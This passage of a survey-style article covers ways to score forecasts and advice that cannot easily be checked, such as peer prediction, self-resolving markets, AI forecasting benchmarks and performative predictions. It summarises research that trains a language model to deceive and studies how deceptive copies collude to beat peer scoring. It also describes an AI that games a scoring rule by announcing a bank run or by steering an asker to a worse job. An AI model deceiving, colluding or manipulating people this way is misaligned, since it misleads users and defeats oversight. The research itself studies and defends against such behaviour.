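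Other forms of peer prediction reward an answer for helping someone predict another answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this idea to evaluate and train language models. A separate model, the predictor, estimates the probability of a second adviser's answer before and after reading the first adviser's. The first adviser receives

score = log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

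If reading the first answer raises the probability of the second from 0.20 to 0.40, the score is log 2, or 0.69. A platitude such as "start-ups carry some risk" would hardly change the estimate, so it would score almost nothing. In theory, if everyone has the same background beliefs and the others are honest, no adviser can gain by being dishonest or vague. Qiu and colleagues prove that this is approximately true even when background beliefs differ, provided the group of advisers and predictors is large and varied.

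To test peer prediction in training, the researchers first used 50,000 false answers to teach Llama 3.1 8B to deceive. They then used peer prediction to pick better and worse answers to the same questions, and trained the model on 120,000 such pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor was about one-sixtieth the size of Llama. Results were worse when a model nearly as large as Llama judged the answers directly.

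Peer prediction was better at detecting deception when the predictor was much weaker than the advisers. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone, so it depends more on what it reads, and a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions. Models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction was still unreliable on single questions. An honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy of the same model on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models.

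The results by subject are discouraging for advice. The table shows how closely average peer scores followed accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All subjects outside science and mathematics | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Qiu and colleagues suspect that background beliefs differ less in scientific subjects than in the humanities. Questions about careers and regret are probably more like the humanities. The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and the score covers the whole text, so changing one "probably" to "possibly" would barely change the score. Anyone scoring hedges would have to apply the method to one short claim at a time.

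### Paying against a later forecast

A forecaster who comes later usually knows more. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use this to reward forecasts that nobody will ever be able to check. Advisers state a probability one after another, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The final forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome, and an adviser who moved the forecast from q₀ to q₁ receives

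payment = r × ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))

If the forecast that the firm will raise again is 0.60 and an adviser moves it to 0.70, the adviser gains 0.066 if the final forecast is 0.80 and loses 0.067 if it is 0.50.

The payment can reward honesty because an adviser's best guess at a better-informed forecast is their own current belief. An adviser who puts the chance at 0.70 knows that a later forecaster with more information may give a higher or lower number, but expects that number to be 0.70 on average.

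However, the later forecaster also sees the adviser's forecast, so the adviser might exaggerate to move the final forecast in the same direction. To prevent this, the last few advisers receive a flat fee, and the others are paid only by how their forecasts score against that of someone several steps later. By then, new information should have outweighed most of the exaggeration. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves the forecast and the score-based payments are zero.

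The proof assumes that advisers start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and hold information that is related only through the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step. Such a market could in principle cover the claim that the asker would regret staying, even if they leave. But little new evidence about that regret would arrive after they left, so the final forecaster might know no more than the first.

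### Evidence from people

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers without knowing the truth. He found only sparse and weak evidence that they work on people, and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The main obstacle is complexity, since a reward can't encourage honesty if people don't understand how their answers affect it. A language model can learn from a reward without any explanation, so complexity may matter less in training one.

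The simpler schemes have done better. In a trial by Karger and colleagues that Lehmann describes, 1,284 people worked on ten forecasting tasks. Those rewarded for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent records, were more accurate than those who received no reward for accuracy. But participants could reasonably assume that the superforecasters were close to the truth, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when ordinary advisers score each other. Lehmann also cites a study by Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring people against a combined forecast improved their estimates of rare events about as much as the Brier score did.

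If a claim might be checked, the scorer may not need these methods. Lehmann notes that a proper score still rewards honesty when only some claims will be checked, as long as the adviser can't tell which. A scorer who could check one claim in ten, chosen at random, could score only those.

### Coordination, collusion and shared errors

Every method that scores answers against each other is vulnerable to coordination. Advisers may settle on an uninformative answer without conspiring, because it is the easiest way to agree. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which participants settled into dishonest patterns more often than the honest one.

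Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, address this problem for models that judge whether answers are correct. For each pair of judges, they count how often both accept an answer, how often both reject it, and how often they disagree in each direction. They then compute

determinant = (both accept × both reject) − (only first accepts × only second accepts)

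For each pairing with another judge, a judge earns the product of the determinants from two separate batches of answers. Judges who accept everything get a determinant of zero and earn nothing. If two honest judges both accept four answers in a batch of ten, both reject four, and disagree once in each direction, the determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. With two such batches, each judge earns 15 × 15 = 225.

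Judges can still be paid for coordinating on something irrelevant. If both accept every long answer and reject every short one, and each batch has five long and five short answers, the determinant is 25 and the payment is 625. The theory excludes this by assuming that only the truth connects the judges' verdicts.

Collusion also defeated peer prediction in one of Qiu and colleagues' tests, which used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a predictor of similar size. The honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. The method worked better with a much smaller predictor, giving mixed results only when three of the four copies were deceptive. The theorems cover an adviser who lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave guarantees against collusion to future research.

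Advisers can share errors without being dishonest. If a scorer estimates error rates from three copies of one model, and the copies always give the same verdict, all three frequencies are equal and the only solution to the equations is an error rate of zero. Knowing the error rates doesn't solve the problem either if the second adviser tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first. In the earlier example, a false claim held with 0.95 confidence scores −0.13 whenever the second adviser makes the same mistake, which is better than a perfect Brier score of 0.

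The usual reply is to choose advisers that differ. Chen and colleagues use judges built on different base models, and Qiu and colleagues found similar patterns when they combined models from different families. But the false answers in the second study came from models that their prompts or training had made deceptive. A misconception that honest models all picked up from the same web pages is harder to detect, because repeating it is a very good way to predict what the others will write.

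Some claims in the job advice come much closer than others to meeting the conditions these methods need.

| Condition | Can the job advice meet it? |
|---|---|
| The second adviser's error rates are known | Yes for raising again, using past start-ups |
| There are many similar, independent claims | Partly for raising again, though one market slump could affect many firms; hardly for one person's regret |
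| Advisers make different mistakes | Doubtful if they read the same news or learned from the same text |
| Advisers don't coordinate | More likely if the scorer chooses them and keeps them apart |
| A later forecaster knows more | Yes for raising again; unlikely for regret if the asker leaves |
| There is a fact to be right about | Not for the recommendation |

The claim about raising again comes closest, but it is also the one whose truth we will eventually learn. A surrogate score has no meaning for the recommendation. Peer prediction can at most reward advisers for giving their real opinion on whether to take the job, and five sincere advisers may all recommend a choice that doesn't suit the asker.

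## Waiting for outcomes and ruling on them

A panel or a second adviser can stand in for the truth about the start-up's next funding round until the 18 months are up, when the scorer can use the real outcome. Using that outcome takes some preparation, because two honest people could disagree in 2028 about whether even a precise-sounding forecast like "It will probably raise again within 18 months" came true.

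### Writing a question that somebody can settle

To turn the sentence into a forecast, the scorer names the event, the date and the source that will settle it. If the advice dates from 1 December 2026, the question might read:

> "Between 1 December 2026 and 1 June 2028, will the firm complete a sale of new shares worth at least $1 million to outside investors? The answer will come from the company register or, if the register doesn't show the amount, from a signed statement by the founders."

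Forecasters call such rules resolution criteria. Each phrase prevents an argument about whether to count, for example, a loan, a $20,000 cheque from a founder's uncle, or a deal that the firm signs in May 2028 and completes in July.

The rewritten question may also be narrower than what the adviser had in mind, which could have been any new money, including a loan. If they would give that a probability of 0.70 but the rewritten question only 0.55, scoring them at 0.70 makes them look overconfident. The rewritten question also leaves out the asker's real concern, which is probably whether the firm can keep paying salaries. A firm that becomes profitable and needs no investors would count as a "no", and a desperate sale of shares at a tenth of their old price would count as a "yes".

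Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, give an invented example of a question that differs from its source. The source, a passage in the style of an intelligence report, warns of "widespread internal violence" in a country. The matching question is whether two groups will clash and cause at least 100 deaths within a week, including at least ten on each side. Anyone could rule on that, but a country could suffer widespread violence without such a clash. In their study of real reports, they left 28 of the 99 questions vague, and the administrators still ruled on all 28.

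A scorer who rewrites a claim should ask readers what probability the advice implies for the new question. If the adviser is still available, it is better to ask them.

### Scoring forecasts in their original words

In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues kept the forecasts' wording and had other people interpret it. Their inferred probability method has four steps.

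1. Someone lists the events that a document forecasts, in the original wording, leaving out any that depend on a condition.
2. Several readers study the document and write down the probability it conveys for each event, whatever they personally believe. The scorer averages their answers.
3. Raters who haven't seen the document research each event and rule on whether it happened. They get a bare statement in the past tense, with no sign of what the document predicted.
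4. The scorer compares the probabilities with the rulings, as for any numerical forecast.

The third step matters because a rater who knew that a document had predicted something might stretch the wording to make it fit.

Lehner and colleagues tried the method on 14 documents about Iran, Iraq, Sudan, South Africa and terrorism. Nine came from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, and three from Jane's, which publishes on military affairs. The other two were National Intelligence Estimates, which set out the joint view of US intelligence agencies. These four events come from the estimate on Iraq.

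| Event, from January 2007 to mid-2009 | Readers' average | Raters | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk resist Kurdish encroachment violently | 0.88 | Yes, don't know | 0.12 |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence in Iraq | 0.83 | No, don't know | 0.83 |
| Syria provides a safe haven for Iraqi Baathists | 0.85 | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 0.50 | Yes, no | No ruling |

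One rater's verdict was enough if the other didn't contradict it. Raters settled 187 of the 237 events in the documents this way, 115 as true and 72 as false. When both raters gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time.

The documents' probabilities looked inaccurate. Their mean absolute error was 0.356, compared with 0.50 for saying 0.50 every time. Absolute error is not a proper score, and an author who called every event certain would have scored 0.385, almost as well as the documents. The average probability was 0.74 for events that happened, but still 0.52 for events that didn't. Calibration looked good, however, with an average gap of only 0.11 between the probabilities and the observed frequencies.

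What authors choose to forecast can make the error large even when calibration looks good. They rarely write about the obvious, and they write more about what they expect to happen than about what they don't. As a result, 61% of the settled forecasts had probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose an author is perfectly calibrated and gives every event a probability of 0.75. Three quarters of the events happen, with an error of 0.25 each, and the rest don't, with an error of 0.75 each. The average error is 0.375, although the calibration gap is zero.

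Lehner and colleagues conclude that calibration is the informative measure for such documents and that error and discrimination mostly reflect the choice of topics. But good calibration is weak evidence of skill here. The share of settled events that happened was 0.615, so an author who gave every event that probability would have had no calibration gap. Lehner and colleagues also point out that error scores become useful again when several advisers answer the same questions.

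### When the raters are wrong

If two raters agree only 79% of the time, some of their rulings must be mistaken. Lehner and colleagues estimate how many. Let a be the chance that a rater is right. If both raters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement of 0.79 implies a is about 0.88. If true and false are equally likely beforehand, a single verdict has a 0.88 chance of being right, and two matching verdicts have a 0.98 chance.

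Mistaken rulings pull the observed frequencies towards one half. If a share t of the events really happened, the expected share that a rater marks true is

observed share = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a)

When 75% of events happen and raters are 90% accurate, they mark 70% as true. Solving for t reverses the effect:

t = (observed share + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

Lehner and colleagues applied this adjustment separately to events with one verdict and events with two. Of the 51 events with a probability of about 0.9, raters had marked 80.4% as true. The adjustment raised this to 84.2%, but the overall calibration curve barely changed.

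The formula is related to the surrogate score, with the same error rate for true and false events, and it also fails if the raters make the same mistakes. It can't help with the 50 events that never got a ruling, which may well include the vaguest claims.

### Intelligence forecasts with numbers attached

A Canadian government unit avoided the guesswork about wording by having its analysts attach a number to each forecast, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". The numbers stayed in internal drafts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made over about six years, and found an average Brier score of 0.074. They split it into three parts:

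0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The score has three parts: the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency of events, the improvement gained by distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, and the penalty for miscalibration. The analysts' discrimination was 0.94 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

The analysts were underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. Moving each forecast to a more extreme point on their scale, for example from 0.75 to 0.9, cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes chose this adjustment using the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones.

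About 20% of the numbered forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and about 16% of all unconditional forecasts had no number because words like "could" and "might" seemed too vague to convert. The main analysis left out both groups. To check the effect, Mandel and Barnes scored the ambiguous outcomes as 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, which worsened the Brier score to 0.090. Giving every unnumbered forecast 0.50 instead worsened it to 0.097. The first check is lenient, though, because a forecast of 0.90 scores 0.16 if the event counts as half true but 0.81 if it counts as false.

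#### A disputed comparison

Stastny and Lehner compared 41 intelligence reports with a prediction market, using the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports. In a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's forecast. This market was open only to US intelligence staff and used points instead of money. Across the 99 questions, the market's mean absolute error was 0.302, against 0.416 for the reports. The market's lead didn't grow when participants had more time to gather news after a report came out, so Stastny and Lehner think newer information explains at most part of it.

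Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that the study may have measured the five readers' own forecasts instead of the reports' forecasts. Each reader gave a personal forecast first, then read the report and inferred its forecast. The two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.52.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
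| Probabilities that readers inferred from the reports | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

Readers working alone did about as well as the market, which weakens the case that the crowd explains the market's performance. Stastny and Lehner had checked whether readers' own views contaminated their reading of the report, and thought the effect was small. The two leaned the same way 61% of the time, compared with 50% if they were unrelated.

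A correlation doesn't prove contamination, because a sensible reader and a sensible report will often agree about the same country. A more basic problem is that most questions had only two or three readers. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities they inferred differed by 0.5 or more. If readers disagree that much about what a report predicts, its accuracy has no clear meaning. Someone scoring job advice this way should recruit more readers and have one group infer the adviser's probabilities and another make any personal forecasts.

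### AI systems on live questions

Current benchmarks for AI forecasters show how well AI can predict the kind of event that settles a claim, but they don't test hedges, because they use precise questions and ask for a number. ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates the rest from regularly updated data, such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a similar contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, which was not statistically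 significant.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasting services. But the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat and has planned a new round of human forecasts.

Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that an adviser can get a good Brier score by repeating a number somebody else worked out. ForecastBench's market questions come with a recent market price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. To measure what the adviser adds, the scorer has to subtract the score that the supplied information would have earned alone.

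Skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional advice. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that the AI systems the Forecasting Research Institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions.

### Letting software write and settle the questions

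Careful forecasting questions take people a long time to write and settle. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave both jobs to AI agents that could search the web. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company analyses. Other agents rejected questions that looked ambiguous, trivial or hard to settle, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. Months later, three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro ruled on each question, and one running on Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed.

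An expert forecaster then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. The software had given the wrong answer to two and answered two more that it should have declared void. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of the questions needed voiding, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

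All three void questions in the sample were void because data was missing. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of figures, and the sources named in the other two questions didn't publish the data needed. This is a good reason to name a fallback source, as the funding question does. The Gemini agents voided none of the 1,499 questions, partly because they accepted snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Requiring the software to quote an allowed source for every ruling would probably catch some of these cases.

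Wrong rulings distort the scores of confident forecasts much more than those of moderate ones. Suppose the software gets one ruling in 20 wrong. For a calibrated adviser, the expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.22 for a "probably" at 0.70, and from 0.048 to 0.088 for an "almost certainly" at 0.95. A scorer should recheck a random sample of all the rulings, and can then use the error rates to correct the average score. Rechecking only the confident claims that were ruled false can only help the adviser, because it misses false claims that the software marked true.

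### Answers that leak into the test

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often test a model on past events, asking it to forecast as if the date were earlier. But the model's training text may already include the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks for signs of inflation in a 2021 statement by the US central bank. If its training text includes later commentary, the model can recall that inflation rose without inferring anything from the statement. Telling a model to disregard the outcome doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcome.

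Even a faint memory distorts the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that moves the forecast a share w of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so

leaked Brier score = (1 − w)² × honest Brier score

Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give a probability of 0.70 to a claim that turned out false. Its Brier score would be 0.49. If leaked information about the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.35, the score falls to 0.12, which is 75% of the improvement the model would get from knowing the answer outright.

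The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie applied the same kind of comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff. The comparison wrongly suggested leakage in four of them. Models have more information about the period close to their cutoff, so their scores decline for later events even when nothing has leaked. Two better checks are looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff and comparing the model with one whose training ended before any of the events.

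The choice of questions can also give answers away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If it appears in a 2025 test made up only of settled questions, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The paper reports this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. Search results can reveal later events too. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 still brought up US politics, although the date became famous only in January 2021.

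The safest test uses events that haven't happened yet. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026), four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, each of which kicked off after the models' training had ended. For faster tests, some benchmarks replace live search with a fixed collection of documents. This prevents leaks through search, but a newer model may have learned the outcomes in training. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists two such benchmarks, including Bench to the Future 2, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025.

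### Scoring before the deadline

Early results are misleading because the funding claim can settle before the deadline only by coming true. Suppose an adviser gives each of 100 start-ups a 0.70 chance of raising money within 18 months, and 70 of them do, spread evenly over that period. After six months, about 23 have raised money, and none can be counted as a failure yet. The table shows what happens if the scorer averages only the settled claims.

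| Adviser | Brier score after 6 months | Brier score after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Says 0.70 every time | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Says 0.99 every time | 0.0001 | 0.29 |

The interim ranking is the wrong way round. For a claim that the firm will still exist in three years, the bias is in the opposite direction, because the claim can be settled early only if the firm fails. The scorer should hold back early results until the full period ends. Paleka and colleagues give an equivalent rule for tests on past events, which is to use only questions where every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

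If someone needs a score sooner, a later forecast can fill in for the outcome, as it does in self-resolving markets. With q as the adviser's probability and r as the later forecast, the interim score is

r × (1 − q)² + (1 − r) × q²

This is the Brier score to expect if r is right. An adviser who said 0.70 would score 0.17 if the later forecast were 0.80, and the scorer would replace this with 0.09 or 0.49 once the outcome was known. Later forecasts tend to be better. On 3,175 settled ForecastBench questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.084 for market prices taken ten days before the forecasts were due and 0.077 for prices on the due date. Few start-ups have a prediction market, but an AI forecaster could supply a new r every month at little cost. The forecaster shouldn't be the same model as the adviser, because that model would probably repeat its own mistakes.

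Another approach is to score the claims that settle soonest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did this for a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. But someone who forecasts well over three years may not do so over several decades.

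An AI adviser may be gone before the outcomes of its claims are known. If a developer withdraws a model after a year, the score for an 18-month claim will arrive when nobody can consult the model anymore. Even a model that stays available forecasts less accurately as its training data ages. The Metaculus review cites a test in which performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years.

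The scorer can still learn by treating a developer's successive models as a series. If three in a row used "almost certainly" too often, users should be wary of the fourth until it has a record of its own. Testing old and new models on the same short-term questions would show whether this had changed. Saving the evidence also helps. Bosse and colleagues stored the web research for each question, so they could later test Gemini 3 Pro on research that GPT-5 had gathered before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

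### Gaming the ruling

An adviser can choose wording that fits any outcome. "The firm's finances will change significantly within 18 months" comes true whether the firm raises money or goes bankrupt. Using blind raters doesn't help, because an honest rater would say "true" in both cases. The scorer can test for this on the day of the advice by describing several possible outcomes to the raters and asking them to rule on the claim for each. If they rule it true in all of them, the claim predicts nothing and the scorer should exclude it.

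Precise wording lets people satisfy the letter of the criteria but not their purpose. Alexander complains that this constantly catches people out in prediction markets. For example, the founders could sell $1 million of shares to a friend and buy them back a month later. To make this harder, whoever writes the question can state its purpose beside the criteria and name an independent person who can void it.

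Advisers can also avoid being scored by making claims that never resolve, either because they carry a condition that is seldom met or because they use terms that no rater could settle. When a document gave no time period, Lehner and colleagues chose one before readers inferred the probabilities, and the scorer should do the same. If the reported share of void claims differs much between advisers, the scorer can recalculate the ranking twice, first with every void claim settled in the adviser's favour and then with every one settled against them. If the ranking doesn't change either time, it doesn't depend on the void claims.

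Choosing easy events improves a forecaster's score without any skill, and comparing the score with a reference corrects for this. In Bosse and colleagues' question set, 29% of the questions resolved as "yes", so a forecaster who always said 0.29 would have a Brier score of about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.134 looks respectable by comparison. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and also compares pairs of models only on questions that both answered.

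ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score on each question. On the 57 market questions that have resolved since the 2024 human round, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, an advantage of 0.017. Choosing near-certain events wouldn't produce this advantage, because the market scores well on those too. ForecastBench also requires forecasts on 95% of the questions and fills any gaps with 0.50, so forecasters gain little by skipping hard questions.

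Rewarding only the top scorer encourages bold bets. Under a proper score, honest advisers get the best average, but not the best chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who faces many questions about US politics in 2025. The forecaster has about an even chance of an excellent score if they pick one winner of the 2024 presidential election and answer every question as if that win were certain.

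The same would happen with start-ups. Suppose the market has an even chance of holding. Each of many firms has a 0.80 chance of raising money if the market holds and a 0.20 chance if it doesn't.

| Adviser | Brier score if the market holds | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.50, the honest forecast | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 0.80, betting on the market | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

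The gambler is a worse adviser on average but beats every honest rival half the time. Adding more start-ups to the test wouldn't help, because the same market affects them all. The scorer needs questions from unrelated fields and several rounds. Rewards should depend on each adviser's score, not their rank, so that the gambler's bad years count too.

Rankings by betting profit need the same caution. In Guo's World Cup test, the four models chose the same favourite in 92% of matches, and none beat the betting market's Brier score. Yet their returns on virtual $100 bets ranged from an 18% loss to a 10% gain.

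## Scoring advice that changes what happens

Comparing a forecast with a later event is fair only if the advice didn't affect the event, and often it does. An asker who believes "you would probably regret staying" will probably leave, so the claim is never tested. Advice can also change the event it predicts. If a widely read adviser writes that the firm will probably raise money again, some investors may take that as a good sign and invest.

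### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) counts a forecast as honest if it still matches the adviser's belief after the adviser has announced it. Several forecasts can pass this test. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the assumed formula for how readers react, announcing a probability of 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 would make the actual probability of a run equal the forecast.

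The Brier score favours none of the three. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance of one rises to about 0.95, and the expected score is 0.054. The calm forecast of 0.10 has an expected score of 0.09, which is worse because lower scores are better. A program that chose its forecasts only for their scores would therefore announce that a run is certain and start a panic.

Most advisers have less influence than that. Suppose the firm's chance of raising again is 0.70 if the adviser says 0.70, and shifts by α points for every point the adviser adds or subtracts. For α below 0.5, a formula from Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the report with the best expected Brier score:

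best report = p + α(2p − 1) / (2 − 4α)

Here p is the honest forecast, and a result above 1 means that the adviser should say 1.

| Influence α | Best report | Chance after the report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.180 |

Exaggerating can improve an adviser's score because it pushes the event towards certainty, and near-certain events are easier to score well on. Other forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely. If an adviser calls an election nearly certain, the favourite's voters may stay at home. In Chan's model of that case, the adviser does best by understating the chance of a likely event. Chan also considers fining advisers who misreport. Larger fines reduce the misreporting, but to impose them an auditor would have to know what the adviser really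 believed.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring report and the resulting chance is at most α times the report's distance from 0.5. If a score-seeking adviser with an α of 0.2 says 0.90, the true chance is within 0.08 of that. For yes-or-no claims, specially designed scores can make the gap as small as the scorer likes, but those scores penalize a mistake at one probability vastly more than the same mistake at another. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can do this. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the reported and resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

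The limit is useful only if the scorer has some idea of α. Private advice to one person hardly affects whether a firm raises money, so α is close to zero. It could be much larger for a chatbot that gives the same forecast to thousands of investors.

A forecast can also make itself wrong. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of one type have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast can be right for them, because a forecast above 70% leads to the extra care and any other forecast doesn't. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best expected Brier score, 0.13, but the patient gets no extra care. Any forecast that would lead to the care has an expected score above 0.41.

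Asking for two forecasts solves this part of the problem. The adviser states the chance of dying with the extra care and the chance without it, and both can be right whatever the hospital does. Advice about a job can likewise include one forecast for taking it and another for staying. But each person makes only one choice, so one forecast goes untested, and the adviser can exploit that.

### The forecast nobody tests

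Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show how in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, using an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. In the job example, success means being better paid in two years. The chance of success is 0.50 if the asker takes the job and 0.25 if they stay, and they choose whichever option has the higher forecast. The adviser knows all this and always gives the correct forecast of 0.25 for staying.

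| Forecast for taking the job | What the asker does | Asker's chance of success | Adviser's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, the honest forecast | Takes the job | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | Stays | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The adviser gets a better score by understating the job's prospects, but this halves the asker's chance of success. The Brier score rewards steering the asker to the worse option here because the result of staying is easier to predict. The problem doesn't show in the adviser's record, because about 25% of the askers who stayed succeeded, as the adviser said, and nobody ever checks the 0.20 forecast for the job.

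Declaring a claim void when its condition isn't met works for a condition like "if the market holds", because the adviser can't move the market. But here the adviser effectively decides which claim will be void.

An adviser is tempted to recommend the worse option only when its outcome is easier to predict. Chances near 0.50 are the hardest to score well on, so with two options, the better one is harder to predict whenever their chances of success add up to less than 1. Advisers on long shots, such as start-ups and risky operations, therefore face this temptation more than advisers on choices that usually go well. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme example in which the adviser prefers an option that is sure to end badly because its outcome is perfectly predictable.

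A human adviser who knew the formula might do this. A language model that learns from past events gets no reward for influencing them, because they have already happened. But Hudson describes several ways a model could still end up steering people. It might choose its forecasts by working out which will score best, or developers might keep the models with the best records, and steering could have produced some of those records.

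### Repairing the incentive

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee both honest forecasts and the best choice when there is a single adviser, the person being advised always takes the option whose forecast they like best, and the rule doesn't depend on which outcomes they want. Each of the main fixes drops one of these conditions.

#### Choosing at random now and then

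Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, have the person give every option at least a small chance. The scorer then divides the adviser's score by the chance of the option that the person took. Suppose the asker follows the higher forecast nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite. An honest adviser expects

0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.1875 / 0.1) = 0.4375

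The chances cancel, leaving the sum of the ordinary scores for both options, so the adviser gains nothing by steering the choice. Saying 0.20 for the job would worsen the total to 0.5275. Without the division, lying would still earn a better expected score than honesty, 0.203 against 0.244.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to questions that are rarely picked.

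Few people would resign or turn down a job they wanted on the roll of a die. Rare choices also make the score erratic, since each result from an option taken one time in 100 counts 100 times. The method suits small, repeated decisions, such as which of two cover letters to send.

#### Giving the adviser a stake

Oesterheld and Conitzer let the reward depend on what the person wants. In effect, the adviser buys shares in the person's result at rising prices, and stops when the price reaches what a share should pay. The number of shares reveals how well the adviser expects things to go. A simple version is

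reward = m × u − m²/2

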